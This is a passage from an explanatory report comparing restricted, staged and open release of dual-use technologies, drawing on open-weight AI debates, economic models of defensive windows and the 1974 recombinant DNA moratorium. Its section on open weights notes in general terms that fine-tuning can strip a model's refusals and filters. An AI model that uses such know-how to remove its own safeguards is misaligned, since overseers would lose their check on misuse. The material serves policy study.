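# Does releasing a powerful dual-use technology to everyone at once raise or lower unforeseen harm? The record in biotechnology and AI

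## What release to everyone means, and the arguments for and against it

A dual-use technology has beneficial and harmful uses that draw on the same knowledge or capability. An AI model that finds flaws in software helps both engineers who want to repair them and thieves who want to break in. Some of the laboratory methods behind vaccines would also help someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. Whoever first holds such a technology has to decide who else may have it, and when. Biologists faced that decision in 1974, when they paused some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. AI companies faced it in 2026, over models that they at first gave only to chosen defenders.

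People who favour restriction want a powerful dual-use technology released to a few people first, because nobody can take back a release. People who favour broad access expect a large public to find problems sooner than a small group would, and they distrust any arrangement that leaves power with the small group. The two camps differ most over unforeseen harm, meaning harm that those who decided on release had not predicted, or had predicted only in general terms. Planners can prepare for a danger they have described in advance, but the outcome of an unforeseen one depends heavily on who notices it first and whether anyone can still stop it.

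### From secrecy to open publication

Several arrangements lie between keeping a technology secret and handing it to the world, and real cases often mix them.

| Option | Who can use the technology | What the holder can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (an agreed or imposed pause on a line of research or use) | Nobody, while the pause holds | Can end the pause |
| Withholding | The developer alone | Can release later |
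| Vetted access | People or organisations that the holder has checked and approved | Can remove a user, provided nobody has leaked a copy |
| Staged release | More people, or people with more capability, at each step | Can stop before the next step |
| Public access with safeguards | Anyone, through a service that the holder runs | Can monitor use, block users or close the service |
| Open publication or open weights | Anyone with a copy | Very little |

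In AI, the important distinction is between closed models and open weights. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and people can use it only through the developer's service. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a developer who publishes them lets anyone download, run and alter the model. This weakens safeguards such as refusals, filters and monitoring. A user with the weights can switch off the filters and train away the refusals by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of new examples.

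Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that the developer of a closed model can identify users, limit how fast they work and block them at any time. With open weights, the developer can at most ask the sites that host the files to stop offering them. Users keep their existing copies and, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, can go on sharing them whatever the developer wants. A company can also correct a fault in a hosted model for every user at once, but a corrected set of weights helps only those who install it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore describe open-weight release as one-directional in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take back weights already released. A scientific paper or genetic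 sequence also cannot be made secret again once it is in print.

Even the more restricted forms of release in the table are only partly reversible. A company that withdraws a service prevents further harmful use but can't undo harm already done. A closed model also may not stay closed, since a thief or a disgruntled employee can copy its weights as easily as any other file.

Release to everyone also does not make a technology immediately usable by everyone. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that in early 2025, running DeepSeek v3, a large Chinese open-weight model, on one's own machines required $256,000 worth of processors, not including servers. Smaller models derived from its sister system ran on a single processor, and the smallest ran on a personal computer. For the most capable open models, Tse and colleagues therefore expect the misuse risk to come mainly from well-resourced actors.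 This is somewhat reassuring, but it won't last if hardware gets cheaper and people find ways to shrink the models. The number of people who can use a published model may keep growing for years without any further decision to release it.

### Misuse, accident and social side effect

Unforeseen harm comes in three kinds, and the breadth of release bears on each of them differently.

Misuse is harm that somebody intends. The unforeseen part is usually the method or the victim, since developers can easily predict that criminals may use a technology, though that prediction is hard to act on. The number of people with access directly affects the risk of misuse, because each new user might have bad intentions.

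An accident requires no ill will. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an example from nuclear testing in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Before the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, physicists calculated that their new bomb would yield 6 megatons, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 8. They assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in it would take part in the reaction. Both did, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons, nearly double the top of their range. The fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The physicists were experts working in secret, with every reason to get the calculation right. Milder accidents of the same sort happen in AI. Tse and colleagues report that developers can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ordinary, harmless data.

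A social side effect arises when a great many people use a technology more or less as intended and the combined effect is harmful, though no single user does anything a safety test would catch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, has a comparable category, "systemic risks", beside malicious use and malfunctions, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* gives effects on the labour market and on human autonomy as examples. It is unclear whether openness matters much for this kind of harm. Tse and colleagues left systemic risks out of their framework because they saw no substantial evidence that open weights make them worse than closed release does, and a closed service with enough users could also change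 a labour market or a school system.

### The Pandora's-box argument

In the Greek myth, Pandora opens a container and cannot put back the evils that escape. Bostrom instead compares inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn. Humanity is good at drawing balls but cannot put them back: "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

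Applied to release, the argument has four premises.

1. Some technologies make it easy for one person or a small group to do damage on a vast scale, and it is hard to tell beforehand which ones.
2. Nobody can withdraw such a technology once it has spread.
3. In a large enough population somebody will use it for the worst purpose.
4. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that the next technology will be safe.

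The conclusion is that the holder of a powerful and poorly understood technology should give it first to a few and widen access only as understanding and defences improve.

Bostrom supports the premises with a thought experiment that he calls "easy nukes". When Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, he did not know enough to tell whether a bomb would be easy or hard to make. It was hard, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a large industrial effort can produce. Partly for that reason, just nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. In that case, cities would have been destroyed even if governments had closed every physics department and confiscated glass.

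The premise about bad actors depends on how many people get access. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them, and he thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. At that rate, a thousand vetted scientists are very unlikely to include even one such person, but eight billion people would include at least eight thousand. Threats of punishment do not deter them, and with the most destructive technologies only one of them has to succeed.

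The more destructive a misuse would be, the less easy it has to be for this argument to apply. If five semi-skilled people could build a weapon in a year, civilisation might survive if it destroyed part of one city, but not if it were a biological agent that killed billions. The argument therefore applies to technologies whose worst single use would be catastrophic, or whose moderately bad uses are so easy that thousands of people will attempt them. It has little force against a tool that helps people write slightly better spam.

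Bostrom illustrates the role of luck by comparing Castle Bravo with an earlier calculation. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and physicists correctly calculated that it would not. In 1954 their successors made a different calculation for Castle Bravo and got it wrong. If the physicists had instead been wrong about the atmosphere, an atomic explosion would have killed everyone. The long run of harmless inventions is some evidence that black balls are rare. But it is a poor guide to inventions of a new type, and the people who made the earlier ones had no special method for avoiding disaster that later generations could rely on.

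Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide variety of motives. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts more than a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and thinks only that it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and worries about the harm from relying too much on governance.

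Secrecy is hard to maintain, and outsiders cannot check whether it is justified. Szilard faced an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information, when he wanted his colleagues to stop publishing on chain reactions. Few of them would listen unless he gave his reasons, but giving them would spread the idea he was trying to contain. The more people who work out a secret, the more likely it is that one of them thinks publication harmless and goes ahead, which theorists call the unilateralist's curse. Outsiders also have to take the danger on trust, because those who keep the secret cannot show them the evidence.

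Bostrom thinks restricted release can gain time, but he does not expect it to save a vulnerable world. He calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure", and the general remedies he examines are far more drastic: surveillance close enough to catch a plotter at work, and a global authority that can bind states. A new and dangerous technique may need special equipment and skill for its first few years, and if laboratories screen their staff during those years, society has time to prepare. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies might sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that not everyone owns a machine. His urn argument therefore supports a policy of "few first" only if somebody uses the extra time to build defences.

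### The case for broad access

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023), is one of the fullest statements of the opposing view. It responds to a white paper, with many authors connected to OpenAI and Google, that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for the most capable AI models. Howard argues that such a model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, and that nobody can guarantee such a device will never do harm. He concludes that a government that insists on this guarantee must limit the public to a narrow service, while people inside the company have full access to the model.

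Howard thinks restricting access to AI is dangerous. If AI becomes as powerful as advocates of licensing fear, he argues, full access to it will be more valuable than anything else. Wealthy companies and states will train their own models, the best of which cost about $100 million to train in 2023, and others will get copies by bribery, blackmail or theft. Society will then be divided into "haves", including large firms, governments and organised crime, and "have-nots" who cannot defend themselves against any of them. He thinks history shows that such large gaps in power end in violence or subjection. He also thinks restriction, like release, would be very hard to reverse once the licensed companies were profiting from it.

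Howard's second theme is defence. He argues that most people are not malicious and will use a powerful tool to make things and protect them. He asks the reader to compare a world where the leading academics in computer security and biological weapons can study a model fully and publish what they find with one where only a handful of people at a company can. People in computer security have long objected to "security through obscurity", which means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. Tse and colleagues are more worried about open weights than Howard is, but they accept much of this. They agree that defenders who hold the weights can adapt a model to their own systems, run it on their own machines and respond to an attack without waiting for a distant supplier.

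The claim most relevant to unforeseen harm is that wide release lets outsiders find problems the developer did not expect. A developer picks testers according to the problems it already expects. Solaiman and colleagues note briefly that when developers of closed models choose outsiders by priority areas of expertise, they may miss contributions that nobody thought to ask for. Kapoor and colleagues add that outside scrutiny of earlier digital technologies, including by the groups that suffered most, revealed problems developers had missed. They caution that published weights make outside investigation possible but do not ensure that anyone does it, and that some questions also require the training data.

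Howard would rather regulate the use of AI than its development. He proposes punishing people who do harm, imposing checks on anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and securing the places where an attack would have to happen, such as machines that print DNA.

### How each side answers the other

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) is the main reply to Howard's argument from open-source software. Seger and colleagues agree that open publication has done more good than harm for most software and for most AI up to the time of writing, but argue that the analogy weakens as models become more capable. When a volunteer finds a bug in a web server, the repair is often short and most administrators want it. A flaw in an AI model takes longer to research, frequently has no clean repair, and persists in every copy whose owner ignores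 the update, as a malicious owner has good reason to do. Attackers can also learn from open weights how to exploit the model, and can fine-tune it to do harmful things it could not do before. Seger and colleagues would seek the benefits of openness in other ways, such as special access for researchers and auditors, staged release, and public oversight of developers' decisions. They want some models held back "at least initially", and possibly opened once society is better prepared. The AI research engineer George Wang (2023), in *Slowing down Pandora's box*, argues more bluntly that there are too many lines of attack for defenders to cover, and that one person choosing one of them is enough to cause harm.

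Supporters of broad access can reply to the Pandora's-box argument that dangerous technologies were never contained to begin with. They can cite Bostrom's own history of the Manhattan Project, which was about as secret as a large project can be. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb four years after the war, and without its spies it would have needed perhaps another year or two. Howard expects AI models to leak sooner, because they are only files. If restriction stops everyone except determined, well-funded attackers, it leaves everyone else less able to defend themselves. To stop those attackers too, governments would have to watch what individuals do with their own computers. Bostrom acknowledges that this could lead to despotic regimes that no rebellion can overthrow, and to a world government that, if captured by a bad ideology, would have no rival to show a better way.

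Howard calls the attempt to control AI pointless because models will spread regardless, yet he also fears that control will concentrate power permanently. Both can be true only if models leak to the powerful and the criminal but not to ordinary people. That may well happen, but the prediction needs evidence. Those who favor restriction need to show that the technology's holders use the time they gain, and that a small group of testers finds most of what matters. Howard's case is strong where a technology's worst use is survivable, because society can then learn from its mistakes in the open. It is much weaker for a harm on the scale of Bostrom's biological agent, after which society may not get a second chance.

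### Marginal risk

Neither argument measures how much a particular release changes. To do that, people on both sides use the idea of marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. In an invented example, fraudsters in a city carry out 100 successful scams a month using search engines and ordinary software, and 110 a month after a new AI model is released. The marginal risk is ten scams a month, so it would be wrong either to blame the model for all 110 or to call it harmless because scams existed before.

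Kapoor and colleagues turned this into a procedure for open models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, sets it out in six steps. The analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk without open models, examines existing defences, gathers evidence of the risk that open models add (the marginal risk), asks how hard it would be to defend against that risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues also checked past studies of seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, and found that most had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. Developers have since adopted the idea. When OpenAI assessed its open-weight gpt-oss models, it put extra emphasis on comparing them with models already available, because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after release.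 *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) names the open-weight models in that comparison as DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all Chinese.

The choice of baseline can determine how risky a release appears. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns of a "boiling frog" effect when each developer measures its new model against its competitors' latest models. In the invented city, a second model that adds another tenth brings the scams to 121 a month. After ten such releases there are about 259 a month, even though every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk.

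Marginal risk has a more basic limit. The procedure begins with a stated threat, so it is a good tool for judging harms that someone has already described but cannot estimate unforeseen ones. Kapoor and colleagues also define the term by intentional misuse, which excludes accidents and social side effects.

### The questions for each case

Past cases can fill some of the gaps in the general arguments, but they have limits. Ziosi and colleagues caution that databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports and over-represent events that drew publicity, and that future incidents need not resemble earlier ones. Restricted technologies are also hard to judge, because if nothing went wrong, the restriction may have worked or there may have been little danger to begin with. This report asks the same five questions of every case, which at least makes the comparison fair.

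- **What did people fear?** The answer has to come from what they wrote before the release, because memory tends to improve a forecast.
- **What happened?** This covers benefits as well as harms, including any benefit that a delay postponed.
- **What did nobody foresee?** A harm that critics had predicted in detail counts against the decision to release, but it is not a surprise.
- **Who found the problem?** If chosen testers found it before release, the case supports giving a technology to a few first. If an outsider found it with a tool that the developer had made public, the case supports broad access.
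- **Could anyone undo it?** The holder may have been able to withdraw the technology, repair it for everyone, or only repair the damage afterwards.

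## Models of when delay lowers harm

### How many uses it takes to find an unknown harm

The chance of finding an unforeseen harm depends heavily on how many times people use the technology. If, in a hypothetical example, each use has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such a harm, and users notice and report it whenever it happens, the chance of seeing it at least once in n uses is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n.

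| Number of uses | Chance that the harm has appeared | Expected number of harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 10% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | About 63% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | About 100 |

If a technology causes harm about once in every 10,000 uses, a small trial will probably miss the harm, which supports the argument for broad access. But if a million uses take place before anyone can react, about 100 of them will cause harm.

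A staged release reveals most of what a full release would, with much less harm. Suppose the developer allows 10,000 uses, reviews the results, allows another 100,000 if nothing has gone wrong, and only then opens the technology to everyone. The first stage causes one harm on average. There is a 37% chance that it reveals nothing, in which case the second stage causes about ten more harms and almost certainly exposes the problem. The expected total is about five harms instead of 100.

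This reduction in harm disappears if the developer can't stop the release. Giving a model's weights to a few thousand people does little to contain it if any of them can pass the file on. The calculation also depends on good reporting. If users recognise only one harm in ten, a trial needs ten times as many uses for the same chance of discovery. Even a trial with no incidents can miss a real risk, since a technology that causes harm in three of every 10,000 uses would still get through 10,000 uses without incident about 5% of the time.

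Some harms won't appear in the early stages of a release. An essay-writing tool may do no damage when one pupil in a hundred uses it, but once most pupils do, teachers can no longer tell from homework who has understood the lesson. Even a carefully monitored small trial would not show this. A trial also can't reveal a harm that affects only people outside it. If the testers are all adult professionals, even a million uses won't reveal a danger only to teenagers. Misuse poses the same problem, because vetting is meant to exclude the people who would misuse the technology. Testers can imitate criminals, but they will try only the crimes they think of.

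### The defensive window

Delay can also give people time to protect themselves by creating a defensive window, a period when defenders have a capability and most attackers do not. *Asymmetry by Design*, a report from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes three ways to give defenders this advantage in cybersecurity. Developers can promote low-risk tools to everyone, give some defenders earlier access to riskier ones, and restrict the most dangerous ones to a few selected defenders.

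The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, asks how long such a window should be and what would make defenders use it. In his model, a bank and an attacker both use AI to search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs every flaw it finds, while the attacker needs to find only one to break in. If the bank gets the AI first, it can repair some of the flaws before the attacker starts looking.

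How hard the bank works on repairs depends on its liability, the share of the damage from a break-in that it has to pay for. If that share is very small, the bank has little reason to spend money on repairs, however long the window is.

An invented example shows why the defender's effort matters as much as the length of the delay. Suppose a bank's software has 1,000 flaws, and the bank has the new model for six months before attackers do. If it repairs 5% of the remaining flaws each month, about 735 are left at the end (1,000 × 0.95^6). If it repairs 20% a month, about 262 are left. Suppose also that an attacker has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding any given flaw in the first month after getting the model. The chance of a break-in that month is then 52% at the slower repair rate and 23% at the faster one, compared with 63% if there had been no delay. At the slower rate, the bank would need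 about 26 months to get down to 262 flaws.

Gans finds that making the bank liable for all the damage can be too strict, even with a defensive window. An attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws quickly will hurry to find one first, so part of the bank's extra spending is wasted. The total cost of stricter liability can then exceed the harm it prevents. A longer window reduces this problem, because the bank does more of its work while the attacker is still shut out. With a long enough window, full liability becomes the best policy in the main case Gans studies, where the bank starts with little exposure. But if the public loses enough by waiting for the technology, a shorter window with partial liability is better.

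Depending on these costs, the best choice in the model is withholding, staged access or immediate release. The trade-off suggests when each one applies:

- **Withholding** makes sense if attackers with the technology would do more harm than general access does good, even after the bank has prepared.
- **Staged access** makes sense if the bank can remove enough danger in a limited time to justify the wait.
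- **Immediate release** makes sense if the public would lose more from waiting than the repairs would save, either because the technology is very valuable or because defenders would do little with the time.

When AI makes searching more productive for both sides, staged access becomes the best choice in more situations, but the ideal window isn't necessarily longer.

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to real AI models. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users then take about nine weeks to install everywhere. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it. At each step, each side has some chance of succeeding in a given week, and better AI raises that chance.

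If both sides have Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws, the estimated chances imply that the attacker is ready after about 7 weeks on average, while the defender ships a patch after about 10. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the attack takes nearly 12 weeks to prepare and the defender usually gets there first. The gap between the two sides therefore protects the defender. When Landolt and colleagues gave both sides the same model and moved from the older GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became about a quarter more frequent and the defender was hardly better off.

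For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best policy in the main calculation was to give the defender exclusive access to the new model for about 168 days. That made attacks about a fifth less frequent than under immediate public release. When the analysis was repeated for four successive upgrades, with the estimates varied each time, early access for defenders came out best in 80 to 95% of the runs.

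The case for some head start is stronger than the case for 168 days in particular. The success rates came from five security experts simulated by an AI model, and the length of the window depends on an assumed cost of delay. With one flaw in the software instead of two, the best window was half as long. Landolt and colleagues also assume that nobody leaks the withheld model or builds an equivalent during the window, and that the defender can see the attacker's progress, which real defenders can't.

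Both models have a single defender, so they cannot show what happens to defenders without early access. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of early access to Mythos Preview, and notes that firms outside it had only considerably less powerful tools. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, raise a similar concern about communities that lack the access or expertise to defend themselves with AI. If attackers move on to these weaker targets, an early-access window may protect the defenders included in it without lowering total harm by much.

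### Gradual adoption while society learns

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that may or may not turn out to be disastrous, whereas the cybersecurity models start from a known kind of danger. In the model, every sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the disaster comes, sectors using the new technology suffer damage, and some of them cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that language models in secondary schools, for example, may be impossible to remove even if they turn out to harm learning.

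Nobody knows at the start whether the technology is disastrous, but each year without a disaster makes that less likely. A sector should switch to it once the gain from switching today exceeds μ × λ × η × L. Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if it is, η is the chance that the sector gets stuck, and L is the value of what it would then lose. Sectors with little to lose should therefore switch first. The others should follow as μ falls, slowly at first and then faster.

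In their illustration, the probability of disaster starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40. If the old technology grows by 2% a year, the best time to take to reach full adoption is about 40 years when the new one grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 when it grows by 3.8%.

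In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume the damage grows with the technology's power, and a short delay gives up little when most of the benefit lies far in the future. If the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, the result reverses, and a faster-growing technology should spread faster.

The 60-year figure is very sensitive to the model's assumptions. The model discounts future losses by 4% a year, so damage that grows by 3.8% a year hardly shrinks in present terms. In that case, its formula implies that getting stuck would cost the worst-affected sector about 2,050 times its current yearly output, compared with about 336 times if growth is 2.6%. A small change in the assumed discount rate would also change these numbers enormously. The model gives a good reason for caution about irreversible uses, but it can't be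 used to set a timetable.

Acemoglu and Lensman also explain why unregulated companies would move too fast. A firm counts only the damage it suffers itself. For example, a social media platform may profit from AI-written disinformation that harms democracy. They show that a government can do better by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for some time while letting other sectors choose freely. This restricts uses rather than people, so it is closer to what Howard wants than to a list of approved users.

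Their most important simplification is to assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. They acknowledge that in practice early adoption might speed up learning or add to the risk. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that their conclusion depends largely on this assumption, because people learn nothing by waiting if they can discover a harm only by using the technology.

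An invented example with the same structure as Gans's model shows the difference. Full use of a technology brings benefits worth $100 million a year. It also has a 35% chance of doing $300 million of damage a year, so on average it loses $5 million a year and a cautious regulator would ban it. But use also produces information. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first year equals the share of people using it. In the second year, the regulator can respond to any harm discovered, and everyone adopts the technology if none has appeared. The table gives the expected result over the two years.

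| Use in the first year | If people can stop using it | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Half | +$27.5 million | +$10 million |
| Everyone | +$60 million | −$10 million |

It is best to give everyone the technology at once if people can stop using it, because any harm will show up quickly. If they can't stop, the best of these three options is to start with half the people, because the information is worth having but a mistake is permanent. A regulator who could learn just as much in a laboratory would have no reason to expose anyone to learn it.

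Gans thinks laboratory tests work best where laboratory conditions resemble those outside, as with medicines and building materials. They work less well where the harm comes from how people react. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change behaviour once it is in general use. Small stages miss the same kind of harm, and the argument for broad access is strongest in these cases.

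But Gans assumes that damage rises in proportion to use and that society survives to apply what it learns. A single use of a technology like Bostrom's "easy nukes" could be catastrophic, so nobody should try to learn about it by using it.

### Whether published knowledge helps attackers or defenders

A scientist with a dangerous finding often can't offer it through a service that might later be withdrawn, so they have to decide whether to publish it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains what determines whether publishing increases or reduces misuse.

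How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. It makes the most difference to people skilled enough to use the finding but not to make the discovery themselves. A state with its own first-rate laboratories may gain little from a paper, and someone who can't follow it also gains little. Publishing working code as well lets less skilled people use the finding.

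Defenders may also already know what is published, or be unable to apply it. Knowledge alone is not enough, because somebody has to work on a solution, a solution has to exist, and it has to reach everyone at risk.

Software flaws have traditionally been easy to fix, because patches are often quick to write, remove the flaw completely and install automatically. Attackers are also quite likely to find the same flaw on their own, so secrecy achieves less. This is a reasonable case for publishing software flaws, at least after the manufacturer has had time to prepare a patch.

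A paper on how to make a dangerous virus may help an attacker directly, but it protects people only if someone can turn it into a vaccine, a treatment or another precaution. Some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine. Even a good vaccine has to be tested, produced and distributed to people who may not want it. If scientists can develop an effective treatment in reasonable time, the balance may shift towards publication.

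Shevlane and Dafoe give other examples of knowledge that mainly helps attackers. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems lock by lock in buildings all over the world. A uranium centrifuge design helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a better shelter.

Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI research to help defenders less than research on software flaws does, because AI often exploits ordinary social habits. When criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, they exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can remove. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research increases misuse in a significant fraction of cases.

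Their account of software already needs some revision. Landolt and colleagues report that the time attackers need to turn a published patch into a working attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. A patch still fixes the flaw for users who install it, but attackers can now quickly use it against those who haven't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity, and says the answer depends partly on decisions about access.

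Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents, unemployment or military instability. It also leaves out the ordinary benefits of open science, so a paper that makes misuse somewhat more likely could still be worth publishing. They reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same work anyway. If every group reasons this way, everything gets published, so they want researchers to ask which rule the whole field should follow.

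### The unilateralist's curse

A field may fail to follow a common rule even if all its members mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse situations in which any one of several people can act for the whole group. In an invented example, ten laboratories each hold the same technology, and releasing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory assesses the risk independently and has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that release is safe.

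If each of ten laboratories independently has a 95% chance of correctly withholding the technology, the chance that all ten withhold it is 0.95^10, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance that at least one releases it. In general, if each of N actors has a probability p of wrongly releasing the technology, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 50 laboratories and the same 5% error rate, it is about 92%. This can happen even if no laboratory is reckless or selfish, because the most optimistic one determines whether the technology is released.

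If several companies have similar models, defenders' time to prepare ends when the first company releases its model. This limits what any one developer can achieve by delaying release.

The formula assumes that the laboratories err independently. If they read the same evidence and share blind spots, they will tend to err together, and the overall risk falls towards 5%. Rivalry and profit, which the formula leaves out, would make a release more likely.

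The same arithmetic applies when any one body can veto a release. If ten bodies each have a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a beneficial release, at least one will block it about 40% of the time. Requiring everyone's consent therefore replaces a bias towards release with a bias against it.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence before deciding, although this risks spreading the secret, which was Szilard's problem. They can hold their own judgement to a higher standard, because someone who is alone in favour of release is probably mistaken. Or they can agree to follow a group decision even if they disagree with it. In the invented example, if release needed votes from at least six of the ten laboratories, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 40% to about three in a million. This works only if all ten accept the result, and the vote may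 leave out the people who would bear the consequences.

One objection is that lone dissenters have done much good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the dissenters who turned out to be right better than the ones who did damage. Thomas Austin, for example, imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859 for some hunting and a "touch of home", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that more conformity would make things worse in a society that already discourages independent action too much.

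Scientists have sometimes managed to agree on a delay. Bostrom and colleagues cite the 1974 pause in DNA experiments, which lasted until biologists met and settled on common rules.

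## Recombinant DNA: the pause of 1974 and the Asilomar rules

### A new way to copy genes

In 1974, biologists paused their use of a technique that moves genes from one species into another. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes how it works. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA called plasmids. A biologist cuts a plasmid open with an enzyme, cuts DNA from another organism in the same way, and mixes the two, so that some loops close up again with a piece of foreign DNA inside. The biologist then puts the altered loop, called recombinant DNA, into a bacterium, which copies the loop each time it divides. The foreign piece is usually less than a thousandth of the bacterium's DNA, but a flask of bacteria makes enough copies of it to study. If the gene is also active in the bacteria, they can produce its protein, such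 as human insulin.

The main reason for concern was that most laboratories used the bacterium *E. coli*. Strains of it live in the human gut, where they can swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* traces the first alarm to the laboratory of Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. Berg was working with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in small laboratory animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the virus's tumour genes might get into *E. coli* and then into laboratory workers. Berg had not planned to put the DNA into bacteria, but he stopped because he couldn't be certain his staff were safe. He also knew that many of the people starting to work with viruses were biochemists, who thought of viruses as chemicals and had never learned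 a microbiologist's safety habits.

### From a letter to a moratorium

By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline into *E. coli*, where it worked. In June, biologists at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a yearly research meeting, voted to tell the US National Academy of Sciences of their concern about the new methods. Singer and Soll (1973), who chaired the meeting, wrote that these methods might create "new kinds of viruses with biological activity of unpredictable nature" and asked for a committee to study the problem.

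The Academy turned to Berg. On 26 July 1974 he and ten others, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), known as the Berg letter. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They advised caution, but no pause, for experiments with other animal DNA. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

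The signatories acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments would be delayed or abandoned. Many scientists protested, but they all observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine.

The moratorium restricted a few uses of the technique for everyone, experts included, but did not make it secret. The technique's inventors had already published the basic methods, and any competent laboratory could use them.

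### Matching the barriers to the risk

About 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. *Trust in Science* quotes one participant, Philippe Kourilsky, who later described the difficulty of finding out the real danger "without taking a minimum of risk". Watson now opposed restrictions and, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025), heckled that nobody could even measure the risks.

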